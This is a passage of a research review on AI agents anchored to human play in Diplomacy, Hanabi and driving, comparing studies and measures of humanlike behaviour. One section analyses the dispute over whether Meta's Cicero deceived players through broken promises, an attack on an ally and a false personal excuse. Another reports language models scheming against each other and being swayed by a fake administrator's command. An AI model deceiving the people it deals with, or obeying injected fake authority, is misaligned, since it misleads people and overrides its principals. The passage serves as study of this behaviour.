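In the earlier example of France and Germany, a joint anchor might give 45% to both choosing Ruhr, 45% to both choosing Munich and 5% to each mismatch. If choosing Munich is worth 0.015 more to each player and λ is 0.03, CoShar piKL raises the probability that both choose Munich to 67%, and the players still match 91% of the time. With separate 50–50 anchors, they would also shift toward Munich but would choose different provinces 47% of the time.

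The full calculation is impractical for Diplomacy because 35 actions for each of seven players give about 64 billion combinations. Cicero's training used an approximation that samples combinations and makes one small improvement to the policy at a time, with λ fixed at 0.03 and an unchanging anchor. Even so, Xu and colleagues report that training needed up to 448 GPUs to generate the games.

The resulting value function worked best when the other players coordinated. Against six imitation agents that chose their actions jointly, an agent using it scored 55%, while one using a value function trained with Diplodocus's method scored 47%. Among search agents that acted independently, Diplodocus's method did better, scoring 26% to 22%. This is good evidence that CoShar piKL captures coordination. However, the joint anchor reflects what people typically arrange in a given position, so training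 couldn't teach Cicero how the words of a particular message affect the rest of a game.

### What is tied to human behavior

Cicero's parts are tied to human behavior in different ways:

| Part of Cicero | Connection to human behavior |
|---|---|
| Predictions of other players | KL penalty with λ from 0.001 to 0.3, before scaling |
| Its own moves | Small penalty with λ = 0.003 |
| Value function | Self-play with a joint human anchor and λ = 0.03 |
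| Requests to other players | Usually limited to actions that people would plausibly propose |
| Wording | Imitation of human messages, controlled by the intent |
| Goal | None: Cicero maximizes its own expected score |

The penalty affects how Cicero pursues its goal, but the goal does not come from human data. Another player's success counts in planning only if it affects Cicero's own score. The research team noted an exception when all of Cicero's options are equally good, for example because it is certain to lose. The anchor then determines its choice, and Cicero may retaliate against a player who attacked it, as a person might.

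Cicero models how its messages affect the current turn's moves, but not how they affect relationships over the course of a game. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages, so two positions with the same board and order history get the same value even if Cicero has just broken a promise in one and made no promises in the other. An ally's anger can influence Cicero's later predictions once the ally complains, but the planner does not account for the consequences of that anger when it decides whether to break the promise.

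Intents also limit what Cicero can plan to say, because they consist only of actions. The dialogue model can ask a question or give a reason, because people do so in its training data, but the planner cannot decide that Cicero should ask what Russia told Turkey or explain a retreat to reassure an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, which could include a tone or the actions of a third player. They found these harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and unusual combinations might have confused the language model.

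Cicero's dependence on human games also makes it hard to adapt. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM in 2022 that AlphaZero could learn Go on a larger board with little extra human work, because it trains entirely by self-play. They expect that a new Diplomacy map or a rule change would require another 125,000 human games and retraining Cicero almost from scratch.

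## What Cicero did in games with people

Meta's team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league on webDiplomacy between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Cicero played against 82 people and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

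### The league

This was a "blitz" league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn and a fixed end after the game year 1908, so a game took less than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 per game.

The two average scores are one result, because the seven players' scores always add up to 100%. The comparison with regular players is more informative, since it shows that only one of them did better than Cicero. Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league, but this is weaker evidence because the tournament ranked its 21 participants by their best three games, which favors those who play more games. Participants could play up to six, and only six of them played five or more.

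Cicero's score doesn't show how much its negotiating contributed. SearchBot and Diplodocus-High averaged 26.6% and 27% against people in no-press games, where players can't talk to each other. The opponents and formats were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the agents, but they show that good planning alone can earn a similar score when nobody negotiates.

In full-press games, a silent player would probably struggle to find allies. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so they added rules that made Cicero talk more than a typical person. For the first two game years, it tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it also wrote to a player whenever its plan involved helping them or attacking a common enemy.

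### Players did not know they were facing an AI

The webDiplomacy site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the team did not tell the league's players that an AI was in their games. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several people had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

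No message during the 40 games indicated that a player thought they were talking to an AI. After one game, a player said in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The team later told all the participants about Cicero and asked for their consent to publish the conversations. Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* describes the webDiplomacy community as very receptive to the researchers.

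Cicero made odd mistakes, such as contradicting its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these went unnoticed because players had little time and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. The players also had no particular reason to look for a bot. Passing as human under these conditions is an achievement for the language model, but it is much easier than passing when people are trying to find the bot.

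### The case that Cicero deceived people

The paper on Cicero says that the team reached human-level play by controlling the dialogue so that the agent was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote on Twitter that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that both claims were wrong. They cite four incidents:

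1. Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
2. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
3. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
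4. After a technical failure had taken Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero won the game in the first two incidents with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

In an online question session in December 2022, the team had already said that Cicero does not always do what it has discussed with a player, because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie" (MetaAI_Official). Andrew Goff, one of the team's Diplomacy experts, added that it only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Park and colleagues published their findings in a journal in 2024. In a statement to the news agency AFP, Meta did not contest the claim about deception (Taipei Times, 2024). Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" and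 said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

### Lies, broken promises and silence

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A player can mislead another by saying something false, by making a sincere promise and then changing plans, or by keeping quiet about an attack, and Cicero's design treats these very differently.

The team worked hardest on the first, through intents and filters. But intents cover only orders, so the planner has no control over what Cicero says about other subjects, such as the girlfriend. People on webDiplomacy talk about their lives, and the language model imitated them. The team had noticed this and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but no such list could be complete. Cicero's answer was false, though the planner did not devise it as a trick.

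The North Sea incident is harder to classify. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. That argument would be strong if Cicero were a person, but Cicero recalculates its plan after every message and isn't bound by the previous one. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the dispute, accepts that each message could technically have matched the plan at the time. Even Cicero's remark to Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him" could refer to a promise made under an earlier plan.

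The essay nevertheless calls this defense absurd, because we expect an intention to last longer than a few seconds. If an agent can drop its plan after any message, the other player learns very little from the fact that it "meant" a promise. Park and colleagues describe the promise to England as conditional on someone invading. A list of orders can't express a condition, so the promise may not have matched a plan even briefly. The planner's intents for each message could help settle this, but Park and colleagues argue from the transcripts.

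Cicero's designers deliberately let it stay silent about its plans, and its value-based filter can stop it from warning the victim of an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. Withholding a plan is normal in Diplomacy, but Cicero also replans, so it can make a sincere promise, find a better move and then say nothing. The other player is left with a false belief that benefits Cicero, even though every message was true to Cicero's plan when it was sent.

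Park and colleagues would call this deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not there is an intention to mislead. "Largely honest" is therefore defensible only in the narrow sense that Cicero's messages about its current orders usually matched its plan at the time. It is a poor description of how safe it was to rely on Cicero's promises. Four selected incidents can't show how often Cicero broke them.

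### Twenty-four games with players who knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 full-press games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. In total, people filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99. Turns lasted ten minutes, most games ended after 14 movement turns, and the players knew they were facing an AI.

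Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they were planning to give. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the planner's intents instead. The human players then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which of the other players were bots.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Wongkamjan and colleagues take the wins as strong evidence of superhuman strategy, but the supply center counts are better evidence. Cicero averaged more centers than people did with every country, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria. Even this comparison may overstate Cicero's skill, because a person usually faced several copies of the same agent.

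To find broken promises and successful persuasion, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into orders. It counted a commitment as broken if a player said they would make a move and then did not. It counted a player as persuaded if they made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. The results were:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
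|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The conclusion about deception depends on counting broken commitments per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and people sent about 107, so Cicero's broken commitments were spread over many more messages. Counted per player, the rates were nearly the same, at about 1.4 broken commitments per game for people and about 1.3 for Cicero.

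The detector was also unreliable. Only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones in the test sample. It could not detect a false promise of alliance because it looked only for specific moves. It also counted changes of plan that a player failed to mention, so it is no better than the transcripts for distinguishing lies from changes of mind.

The detector was more accurate for persuasion, and the gap between 21.1% and 10.9% is large. Cicero may argue less well, or people may have been less willing to follow a player they suspected of being a bot. Cicero's score may also be lower because it asks for moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make, and a player who was going to make the move anyway does not count as persuaded. In that case, the score would be low even when Cicero's messages helped two players coordinate.

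### What players believed about Cicero

People thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. These judgments are nearly useless as a measure of actual lying, because recipients spotted only five of the 45 deliberate lies people told each other and marked 157 other messages from people as lies. The higher figure for Cicero shows distrust, which its contradictions and mistakes may have made worse.

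People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divide both by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people were between two and three times as likely to lie to Cicero as to each other, not six times. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero would not hold a grudge.

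The study also reports that players could reliably identify Cicero. Their average F-score, which combines how many bots they found with how often their accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. The final score alone doesn't show that they could tell Cicero from a person. In a game with three people, four of a player's six opponents are bots, so a player who accused everybody would score 0.80, if the score measures the detection of Cicero. But the rise during the game, and the better results of players who had met Cicero before, suggest that people did learn something.

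These players trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, although it broke promises about as often as they did. Telling the league's players about the AI might therefore have made Cicero's results worse, as the team expected.

### Does it matter what Cicero says?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three either wrote freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old human games. The better of the first two conditions added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

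This agrees with the Meta team's own simulations, in which better messages did not raise Cicero's score. Neither result is strong evidence about how people would respond. A person who receives a random message from another game will soon stop trusting the sender, while Cicero does not form a general judgment of another player's competence. Wongkamjan and colleagues are probably right that Cicero won mainly through strategy, but the evidence from games with people is indirect, because no one removed or scrambled Cicero's messages in those games.

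### Language models without a Diplomacy anchor

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without training on the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that gives each model a text description of the board and a list of legal moves, and lets it keep a private diary. The models have no search algorithm, value network or imitation policy for Diplomacy. But they have learned from a great deal of human writing, so unlike DORA, they are not free of human influence.

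In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally scored higher. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, a mistake that Cicero's planner avoids by choosing among legal actions. The smaller models also tended to leave their units in place. Mistral-Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold, but this fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the new instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three.

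We might expect wasted turns like these from a player that has read about Diplomacy but has not learned how people play it. An imitation policy would supply that knowledge, but here a page of advice supplied much of it. These models were also from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

The models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without being trained to. One result suggests that good relations can also restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 stayed unusually friendly with the other countries even as its army grew. It scored about the same as Kimi-K2, a model with worse relations, in full-press games, but clearly higher in no-press games. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a model can show some loyalty without a penalty for departing from human play, although comparing two models can't establish that this reluctance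 explains the scores.

Another experiment tested how easily the models could be persuaded. Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy, had one round of negotiation to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked far more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the most successful of these tactics and changed relations more than twice as much. The models receiving the messages were all copies of Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to persuade. Cicero's planner gives it some protection against such messages.

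None of these games included people, and their scoring differed from the league's, so they can't show whether a modern language model would be a better or worse ally for a person than Cicero.

### No Cicero without anchors

Neither the league nor the 24 later games included a version of Cicero without its human anchors, so they cannot isolate the anchors' effect. They still show that an agent with human anchors can beat most people at a game of negotiation, and that such anchors do not guarantee that it keeps its promises. The second finding is unsurprising, since human Diplomacy players break promises too, and an anchor built from their games does not make betrayal rarer than it is among them.

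The games can't show that the anchors made Cicero more cooperative. Its language model imitates people whatever the planner does, which may be enough to explain why it passed as human. Its intents, filters or value function could also be why people were willing to work with it. The penalty on Cicero's own moves was small, so the anchors probably mattered more for predicting other players, but this is an inference from the design.

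A direct test would keep the language model, filters and value function and remove only the anchors, first from Cicero's own moves and then from its predictions. If scores varied as much as they did for Diplodocus, 40 games with each version could detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 games with each. Kept promises and useful support orders occur many times in every game, so counting them might reveal an effect in fewer games. It would also measure cooperation directly, which scores do not.

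## Trials of human-anchored agents in Hanabi and driving

In Diplomacy, a player can score well by helping other players or by outplaying them. In Hanabi, all players share one score, which measures how well they cooperate. Drivers have their own destinations but share an interest in avoiding crashes. Researchers have tested human-anchored agents in both Hanabi and driving, but only one of the studies below used people as partners. The others used learned models of people, recordings or other programs.

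### How Hanabi works

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered from 1 to 5. The team tries to play each color in ascending order and scores one point per card, so a perfect game is worth 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint points out every card of one color or number in the partner's hand. It uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. The game ends after three wrong plays, and in these studies the team then scores zero.

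In Hanabi, the literal content of a hint is rarely enough to decide what to do. If a player points out a single red card, the partner learns its color but not its number. Many experienced players treat such a hint as a request to play the card immediately, so a player who meant "keep this card for later" may cause a wrong play.

### piKL-SPARTA: search with a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on most of a set of 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They combined it with SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games, and called the result piKL-SPARTA. On each turn, the program does the following:

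1. A neural network guesses which cards the player may be holding.
2. For each legal action, the program simulates the rest of the game many times, with the imitation policy playing both hands. The average final score is Q(a).
3. It samples an action using the usual piKL formula, with the imitation policy as the anchor.

The table shows how well each version predicted human moves and how it scored with a copy of itself:

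| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Average score, sampling actions | Average score, always taking the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| λ = 10 | About the same | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

These values of λ are much larger than in Diplomacy because the maximum score is 25 instead of 1. At λ = 10, an action that lowers the expected score by 10 points keeps 37% of its original odds, so search mainly makes moves that could ruin the game less likely.

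The jump from 8.8 to 15.2 overstates the benefit of search at λ = 10. An agent that samples its moves will sometimes pick a bad one, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. Always taking the likeliest action avoids most of these mistakes and raises the imitation policy's score to 19.7 without search. Search at λ = 10 then adds 2.3 points.

In Hanabi, search with no penalty for departing from the imitation policy scored worse than search with a small one. Each player assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, but the partner is searching too. The penalty keeps both players close enough to that policy for the assumption to be roughly right. It also keeps the game in situations similar to those used to train the network that predicts the hidden cards.

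### Training a partner for people

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used similar data to build piKL3, an agent designed to play with people. They built it in three stages:

1. **piKL-IL** models human partners. Two players using piKL search play 250,000 simulated games, each with a λ drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A network then learns to imitate them at each level of λ. A high λ stands for an ordinary player and a low λ for a strong one.
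2. **piKL-BR** learns a best response to those partners. It chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a), where λ = 0.1 and τ is the original imitation policy.
3. During play, the agent also runs a piKL search with λ = 2. The anchor at this stage is piKL-BR, and the search is meant to catch serious mistakes in positions that training did not cover.

The second-stage penalty is weak. An action ten times rarer in human play than another needs an advantage of only 0.23 points out of 25 to offset it. Relative to the range of scores, the penalty is close to the one on Cicero's own moves.

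The simulated partners may also be less varied than the design suggests. Pairs of them averaged from 21.8 points at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1, while the human games in the training data averaged 15.9. Even pairs of "ordinary" simulated players therefore scored much higher than the average pair on the website.

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an unpenalized best response to the plain imitation policy, much like BRBot in Diplomacy. In the first trial, 56 testers each played with this baseline, with piKL3 and with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat and did not know who their partner was. The average scores were:

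| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The other two testers were newcomers. Hu and colleagues say that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but its 2.6-point lead has a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the games as independent. The two agents performed almost equally well.

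The groups at each skill level were small, but experts did very well with other experts and much worse with either agent. They also had trouble with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, and that many of them play on other websites, so the training data contained fewer of their games. An agent anchored to human play is anchored to the conventions of the particular people whose games it was trained on.

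In the second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the baseline. They achieved perfect scores in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline.

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games. These match one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for piKL3. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, so the advantage is plausible but not established. The study also can't show which of the three stages helped, because the baseline had none of them.

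### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers learned stand-ins for human partners, called human proxies. Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies through an online service, but they can't download them and train against them.

The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. All the games used the H-Group conventions, a documented set of strategies that players combine in different ways. The team first trained imitation policies, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty. The two proxies for two-player games average 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, up from about 19 for their imitation policies. They predict about 63% of human moves, a few percentage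 points fewer than the imitation policies did.

To see what the penalty does, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight agents from the same imitation policy and changed only the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.2 means that the penalty makes up 20% of the training objective and reinforcement learning the other 80%, so these weights are not comparable with λ in piKL. Some of the results were:

| Weight of the penalty | Top-1 accuracy | Perfect games with a copy of itself |
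|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% |

In self-play, the agents with penalty weights of 0 and 0.01 scored higher than the imitation policy, but they played badly when partnered with it. Agents with larger weights played well with it. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a penalty during training preserves human conventions, because the agents had the same starting point and training method. However, the agents were tested only with other programs as partners.

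The leaderboard is less favorable to human data. Entrants get only 1,858 two-player games to learn from. The main two-player results with the proxies were:

| Method | Human games used | Average score | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to imitation | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
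| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which discourages private codes. It did best, although it used no human games. Self-play with a penalty, the method that produced the proxies, did poorly here because its anchor, an imitation policy trained on the small dataset, predicted only 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for one trained on the full dataset. With the full dataset, a best response to the imitation policy scored 22.6.

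The last column suggests that an agent's similarity to people may have little to do with its score. Imitation predicted human moves best, with the lowest cross-entropy, but had by far the lowest score. The best response to imitation predicted human moves very poorly but scored well with the proxies.

The released games are not typical of human play either. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026), they exclude scores below 13 and average about 23.4 points, while a wider collection from hanab.live averages 18.5. The full training set for the proxies averages 23.1. Success with the proxies is therefore evidence mainly about strong players with shared conventions rather than beginners.

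In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported the highest scores yet with the proxies. They gave language models with coding tools a written description of basic H-Group conventions, and the models wrote programs that follow them. They then trained a new agent by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the actions of such a program. Anchoring can therefore work without a policy trained on human games, at least when people have written their conventions down.

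### Self-play with an anchor in traffic

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to driving. Their simulator recreates nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each simulated car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the place where the recorded car ended up, and nothing otherwise. The simulator removes cars that crash or leave the road.

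The agents learn by self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training minimizes

(1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where L_PPO is PPO's usual loss and λ = 0.06. The anchor τ is an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. As in AlphaStar, the penalty applies only during training. Its KL divergence runs in the same direction as in tree search.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of themselves driving all the cars and then with one agent among replayed human drivers:

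| Agent | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among replays | Collided, among replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play agents performed almost equally well among copies of themselves, but the one trained without a penalty collided nearly twice as often among replayed drivers. The penalized agent's collision rate of 14.7% is still far too high for real driving and no better than the imitation policy's. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report an improvement over imitation (10.1% compared with 12.0%), but only in the 200 scenes used for training.

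### More simulation and a little human data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in up to 50,000 scenes. The reward now included a penalty of 1 for crashing or leaving the road. The training objective was the usual PPO loss plus 0.075 times the KL divergence.

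Researchers varied the amount of human driving data used to build the anchor and tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. A collision is at-fault if the agent drives into a vehicle in front of it, but not if a replayed car hits the agent from behind.

| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replays | At-fault collisions among replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
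| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Anchoring to thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data reduced them little further. SMART, an imitation model trained on all 500,000 Waymo training scenes, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and collided with copies of itself 6.1% of the time. The anchored agents left the road slightly more often than the agent without a penalty (1.4% for the 30-minute anchor, compared with 0.6% without a penalty).

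The small amount of human data was enough only because the agents also trained in many different scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 training scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to about 14%. Training in varied kitchens similarly helped Overcooked agents work with new partners.

Another driving study, *SPACeR* (2025), anchored self-play to a large pretrained model and replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during most of its training. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that the replay makes it hard to separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of the recorded road users. They avoided the problem by having the agents control everyone in the scene.

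### How the unanchored driver drifts

In both of these studies of human-regularized driving, agents with and without a penalty became similarly good at the task during training, but without the penalty, the KL divergence from the human anchor kept growing. In the 2026 study, both kinds of agent completed almost 100% of their routes, so the drift did not show up in their completion rates.

Most of the visible difference was in speed. The agent without a penalty finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored agent took 6.4 seconds. The agent without a penalty was typically 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, compared with 5.6 meters for the anchored agent. The sideways differences were much smaller, at 2.4 and 1.3 meters. The fast driving also made crashes worse. About 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions by the agent without a penalty changed the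 car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of the anchored agent's 62.

The anchor seems to serve a different purpose in driving than in Hanabi. In Hanabi, the score is the players' goal, and the anchor helps select a convention. The driving reward leaves out most of what people care about on the road, and PPO's discounting of later rewards favors arriving as soon as possible. Some of the anchor's benefit may come from filling in those missing goals, and a penalty for speeding might have achieved part of the same improvement. Cornelisse and colleagues mention an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, that learned naturalistic driving through self-play without human demonstrations, but it needed nine individually tuned reward terms.

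### People, proxies and recordings as partners

The kind of partner limits what each of these tests can show:

| Partner | Studies | How it responds to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Hu and colleagues | Can adapt, become confused or learn over several games |
| Learned proxy | Dizdarević and colleagues; Chirra and colleagues | Responds as its training allows |
| Recorded driver | Cornelisse and Vinitsky; Cornelisse and colleagues | Does not respond |

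Only the trials with people measure cooperation with people directly, but they are small and noisy. Proxies allow thousands of games, enough to detect small differences, but a good score may depend on quirks of the proxy. Hu and colleagues' baseline averaged 23.2 points with the imitation policy it had trained with, but only 16.7 with the 56 human testers. Dizdarević and colleagues say that their proxies still need to be validated in games with people.

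A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the agent does. Replays can therefore show whether an agent fits into traffic that does not react to it, but not whether a real driver would brake, swerve or wave it through. Some collisions are also unavoidable because the recorded car cannot stop. Agents can also specialize in driving among replays. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents against replays, the at-fault rate among replays fell to 0.2–0.3%, but it was 0.8–1.2% when the agents drove among copies of themselves.

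Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among simple rule-based cars that keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed cars, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among rule-based cars. With the three-hour anchor, the rate among rule-based cars was 3.6%, about the same as without an anchor. Unusual driving may matter less when other cars can react to it, or the rule-based cars may be too unlike people to reveal the problem. Cornelisse and Vinitsky propose tests with people driving in virtual reality, which could help distinguish these explanations.

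## What "humanlike" means in these studies and how well it is measured

The word "humanlike" covers at least four properties of a game-playing agent, and an agent can have one of them without the others:

| Property | Common measures |
|---|---|
| It predicts what people in general will play | Top-1 accuracy, negative log-likelihood, KL divergence from an imitation policy |
| It predicts what one particular person will play | The same measures on that person's games, identification of players by style |
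| Observers take it for a person | Detection tests, expert judgment |
| People find it easy to work with | Scores with human partners, ratings, requests for another game |

Most of the evidence for human-regularized planning concerns the prediction of people in general.

### Predicting people in general

In the earlier position where people play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, an agent that always plays A has a top-1 accuracy of 60%, the highest possible. But people choose a different move 40% of the time, and the agent never does. This difference grows over a whole game. If the most common move has a probability of 60% on each of 40 turns, a person who chooses independently each time would play it on every turn in about one in 750 million games, while the agent would do so in every game.

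An agent that samples its moves with exactly the human frequencies has the same top-1 accuracy, because A is still its most probable move. If researchers instead count how often the move it plays matches the human's, its score falls to 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) because it varies its play as much as people do.

Negative log-likelihood accounts for the whole distribution, but it can still favor a model that plays like no actual person. Suppose half of all players attack on two successive turns and the other half defend on both. A model given only the current position, which doesn't reveal the player's type, scores best by assigning each option 50%. When it plays, it attacks once and defends once in half of its games, which no person in this example does. The measure is also of little use for an agent that commits to a single move, as Cicero does. The agent's loss is infinite whenever a person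 plays a different move, even if its own moves are ordinary.

Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing would match about 3% of human moves, since a chess player has more than 30 legal moves on average. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that one strong version of Leela, which was trained without human data, matched 40%, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. People and engines often agree because a move is clearly good or nearly forced. Maia's accuracy of just over 50% is therefore less impressive than a comparison with random guessing suggests, though Maia does capture differences between skill levels that Leela misses.

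Another approach is to look for specific human habits, since an overall accuracy figure would not show which ones a model has missed. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela in games against Stockfish and chose at random between their recommended moves, which could take Maia into positions unlike those in its training games. Maia still favored captures, checks and castling, in line with documented human tendencies. However, it did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did, although people tend to prefer advancing.

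### Measuring distance from the anchor

An agent penalized for departing from an imitation policy will usually end up close to that policy. A small KL divergence between the two shows that the penalty worked, but treating it as evidence that the agent is humanlike is circular. Jacob and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most about D/λ, and this bound would hold even if the imitation policy were replaced with one that played at random.

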